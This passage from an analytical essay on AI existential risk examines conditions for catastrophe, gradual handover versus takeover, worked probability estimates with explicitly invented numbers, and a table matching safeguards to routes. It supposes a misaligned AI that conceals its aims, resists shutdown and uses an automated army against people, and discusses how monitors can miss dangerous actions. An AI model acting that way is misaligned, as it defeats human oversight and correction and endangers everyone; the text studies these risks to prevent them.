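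A harder case is a brief accident in which an automated laboratory releases a disease by mistake. Someone switches off the AI within the hour, but the disease kills everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for cases like this, in which one short action starts a process that continues without any AI. During that hour, the laboratory's AI could affect every person alive, even though it never governed anyone or controlled an army.

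The condition holds only if that ability counts as effective power. Lasting power is therefore not strictly necessary. It may still be necessary in practice for extinction, since Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An accident might more easily cause a collapse, but something would have to prevent the survivors from ever rebuilding.

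### Power that works against people

Stix and colleagues propose a narrower condition, that loss of control is plausible only if an AI malfunctions. They count misalignment as one kind of malfunction. The other is a "pure malfunction", an error that does not come from wrong goals. For example, when users asked one of OpenAI's early language models what a certain rare string of letters referred to, it explained the word "distribute". An error that strange in a missile warning system could be disastrous, even if the system had exactly the goals its designers wanted.

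Gradual handover may involve no malfunction, because each AI could do what its operator asked while people lost their influence. This does not refute Stix and colleagues, who leave disempowerment out of their analysis. But a condition that covers every route has to be about the effects of AI's power, regardless of the AI's goals or how well it works.

A handover that people freely chose is the hardest case for this condition. For example, every country might spend years debating whether to let AI make all major decisions permanently, with honest advice from AI, and then approve the handover in a fair referendum. The AI keeps its promises, and people are healthy, rich and content, but they can never reverse the decision.

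If only people's welfare matters, this future is not a catastrophe, so it is not a counterexample. If influence over the future matters in itself, this future may be a catastrophe, but then losing that influence is also against people's interests. The condition holds on either view. Cappelen and his co-authors would probably not call this outcome a failure to survive. They apply that term to extinction, near-extinction and the loss of meaningful choice over one's own life, but not to AI rule that leaves people free in their personal lives.

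The voters can also consent only for themselves. Their grandchildren would live under an arrangement they had not chosen and could not change. Voters can elect a new parliament to repeal a bad tax, but not to reverse the abolition of all future elections. The referendum would be much less troubling if later generations could hold another one.

Vredenburgh points out that if AI took most of the world's resources, people might survive and keep their freedom but live so badly that the outcome was as bad as extinction. This would be another way for AI's power to work against people, although it is not one of the three endpoints this analysis started with.

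### Correction that fails permanently

In the laboratory accident, people noticed the problem and switched the AI off within an hour, but they died anyway. The condition therefore holds if correction has to come in time to prevent a permanent loss, but not if stopping the AI is enough to count as correction. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish stopping one component from stopping the process it belongs to, which may continue through other machines or through people who have already acted on the AI's output.

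Even a long failure of correction need not be permanent. Chin compares sudden loss of control to the 1973 coup in Chile, which overthrew an elected government and led to 17 years of military dictatorship. The coup shows how quickly a government can lose power to a coordinated opponent, but Chileans eventually got democracy back. A ruling AI might be harder to outlast, since it would not grow old and might not need human supporters.

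An AI that wants to avoid being shut down might still be unable to prevent it, just as a prisoner who wants to escape may be unable to get out of a secure prison. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading arguments about AI shutdown support the claim that shutting down an AI would be difficult enough to cause a catastrophe. It concludes that a clearer understanding of the problem may undermine some traditional arguments for existential risk, and finds that some technical solutions carry a high alignment tax.

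### Whether the conditions are too broad

A critic could say that these conditions explain nothing. If AI has vast power, uses it against people's interests and nobody can put things right, that is already an AI catastrophe. The hard cases strengthen this objection, because each condition holds in them partly because it was broadened. "Effective power" had to include one hour in a laboratory, and "human interests" had to include whatever makes permanent disempowerment bad.

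The objection is largely right about the three conditions taken together. They come close to defining catastrophe, so they can't show that one is likely, and they give much less detail about how it would happen than the steps of the takeover story do.

But the conditions can occur separately. In the 2010 Flash Crash, which Chin also describes, trading algorithms helped cut the value of American shares by almost $1 trillion. The algorithms had great power and it worked against people's interests, but the loss was not permanent, because prices rebounded less than half an hour after they began to fall. An AI could also have vast power that nobody could take away, yet use it well. Bales's distinction between AI gaining power and humans losing it allows for this. And a medical AI that causes one patient's death does permanent harm without having vast power.

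The list of what every catastrophe requires is useful for prevention, even though it is close to a definition of catastrophe. Fire requires fuel, heat and oxygen, so firefighters can smother a fire they can't cool. Similarly, people who can't be sure of an AI's goals can still limit its power or make sure they can replace it.

The list also helps show which questions a piece of evidence leaves open. For example, a test showing that a model does not scheme removes one reason why correction might fail, but it provides no evidence about whether the operators could manage without the model.

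### Adding up the routes

In the worked example with invented numbers, concealed takeover had a 3% chance of happening and the overt branch added 0.9%, for a total of 3.9%. Suppose that gradual handover has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe. The general rule for combining them is:

P(takeover or handover) = P(takeover) + P(handover) − P(both)

If takeover and handover catastrophes never happen together, the total is 5.9%. Concealment is present in 3 of those 5.9 percentage points, or about 51% of catastrophes, provided that no AI hides its aims during the handovers. If every handover catastrophe is also a takeover catastrophe, the total stays at 3.9% and concealment is present in about 77%. With partial overlap, the total falls between these two figures.

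The 2% includes handovers to well-aligned AI. If only half of that 2% involved misaligned AI, the total risk from misaligned AI would be between 3.9% and 4.9%.

Routes to catastrophe can overlap. For example, a country could automate its government and army until people have no realistic way to take back control. A misaligned AI that has been hiding its aims might then use the army to kill or imprison anyone who objects. This future would count toward both the risk of takeover and the risk of handover, so adding the two estimates would count it twice.

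Shared causes make such overlaps more common. Fierce competition could lead companies both to skip safety tests and to replace their staff more quickly. Suppose competition becomes this fierce in one future out of ten, and both routes to catastrophe are possible only in those futures. There, takeover has a 39% chance and handover an independent 20% chance. The overall chances are still 3.9% and 2%, but both now happen in about 0.8% of all futures. That is ten times the overlap we would expect if the routes had no common cause, and it lowers the total risk to about 5.1%. In this example, preventing the fierce competition would remove the risk from both routes.

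Shared causes have the opposite effect on safeguards. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that humanity's prospects depend on whether the weaknesses in their four layers of protection are independent. In the earlier example of four independent safety measures, each with a 50% chance of failing, all four failed about 6% of the time. If a single cause made them fail together, all four would fail 50% of the time.

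Researchers can avoid double counting by defining routes so that no future belongs to two of them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a probability tree that splits after an AI takeover into a misaligned AI branch and an aligned AI branch. Both branches can lead to doom, but they can't both happen, so the probabilities of doom on each can be added. The tree is less useful for studying gradual handover because it assigns no existential risk from AI to a future without a takeover. It would include a slow handover only if that counted as a takeover.

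Sienicki and Sienicki divide futures by whether AI causes a disaster on the scale of civilisation:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(disaster) × P(permanent loss | disaster) + P(permanent loss without a disaster)

With invented numbers, a 4% chance of disaster and a 30% chance that the disaster leads to permanent loss give a 1.2% chance of permanent loss through disaster. Adding a 1% chance of permanent loss without a disaster brings the total to 2.2%. These two chances can be added even if the same pressures contribute to both.

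### Which safeguards cover which routes

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend a pathway-and-barrier approach, in which researchers list the changes each route to catastrophe requires, then ask what could prevent each one. A barrier blocks only the routes that require the change it prevents.

The next table gives rough judgements of how much four kinds of safeguard would help on each route:

| Safeguard | Concealed takeover | Overt misalignment in use | Granted authority | Gradual handover |
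|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception | A lot, if people act on the result | Little, because people already know | Some, if the AI is hiding something | Little |
| Securing systems | A lot | A lot | Little, because the AI already has access | Little |
| Limiting authority | Some | Some | A lot | A lot, if rivals accept the same limits |
| Keeping decisions reversible | Some, until the AI can resist | A lot, because stopping costs less | A lot | A lot, if people keep the skills to take over |

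In the worked example, a perfect test for hidden aims removed about 62% of the risk from the two takeover branches. Adding a separate 2% risk from gradual handover brings the total to 5.9%, and the same test then lowers it to 3.5%, a reduction of only about 41%. Halving the chance of escape would lower the total to 3.95%, and halving the risk of handover would lower it to 4.9%.

Detecting deception also becomes harder as AI becomes more powerful. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that arbitrarily powerful systems require arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms, and that people can only make these mechanisms so reliable. If a monitor has a 99.9% chance of catching each dangerous action, independently of the others, it has about a 63% chance of missing at least one out of 1,000. The harm from a missed action depends on what the AI is able to do, so limiting the AI's authority makes an imperfect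 monitor more useful.

Limits on authority also have gaps. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of an AI that can read a database but not change it, yet can still influence people who rely on its reports. Requiring several approvals may not help much if the reviewers all use the same AI model, because they could all make the same mistake.

Rules applied to one decision at a time may also fail to catch a gradual handover. Vredenburgh explains that a precautionary rule, which forbids actions with a high enough chance of serious harm, might permit each use of AI because it adds very little risk, yet forbid all of those uses taken together. Someone therefore has to keep track of the combined risk.

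The timing of safeguards also differs between the routes. Chin puts most safeguards against a sudden loss of control before deployment, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. More of the protection against a gradual handover has to come after deployment.

Some safeguards may work against each other. Cappelen and his co-authors suggest cooperating with AI so that it is content to coexist with people, but think humanity's plans to control AI could create conflict. Strict monitoring might therefore make an AI less willing to cooperate. They also suggest using accidents to build support for a ban on more powerful AI. Vredenburgh replies that a connected system may absorb small shocks until it is close to collapse. Before the financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from other banks, so their problems did not lead to stricter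 regulation.

Central banks use stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. A government could similarly run a tax office without AI for a week each year. If the staff couldn't manage, the government would learn that its decision to use AI was no longer easy to reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki add that backup systems have to be independent of whatever they are meant to replace. A manual procedure is no use during an AI failure if the only copy is in the AI system.

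The share of AI disasters that people recover from can be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose 4% of futures contain an AI disaster and people recover from 70% of those disasters, which leaves a 1.2% risk of permanent loss. A new safeguard then halves the number of disasters, mostly by preventing mild ones, and people recover from only 50% of those that still happen. The recovery rate has fallen, but the risk of permanent loss has also fallen, to 1%.

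Gradual handover is especially hard to measure. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures do not distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, a count of decisions made with AI would rise just as much in an office where staff signed whatever it produced as in one where they used it to check their own reasoning. Planting errors in the AI's work would help tell the two offices apart. But a reader of the post warns that oversight can also fail because an institution is slow to respond or afraid of legal liability. Staff might catch every planted error and still keep quiet about a real one that could lead to a lawsuit.
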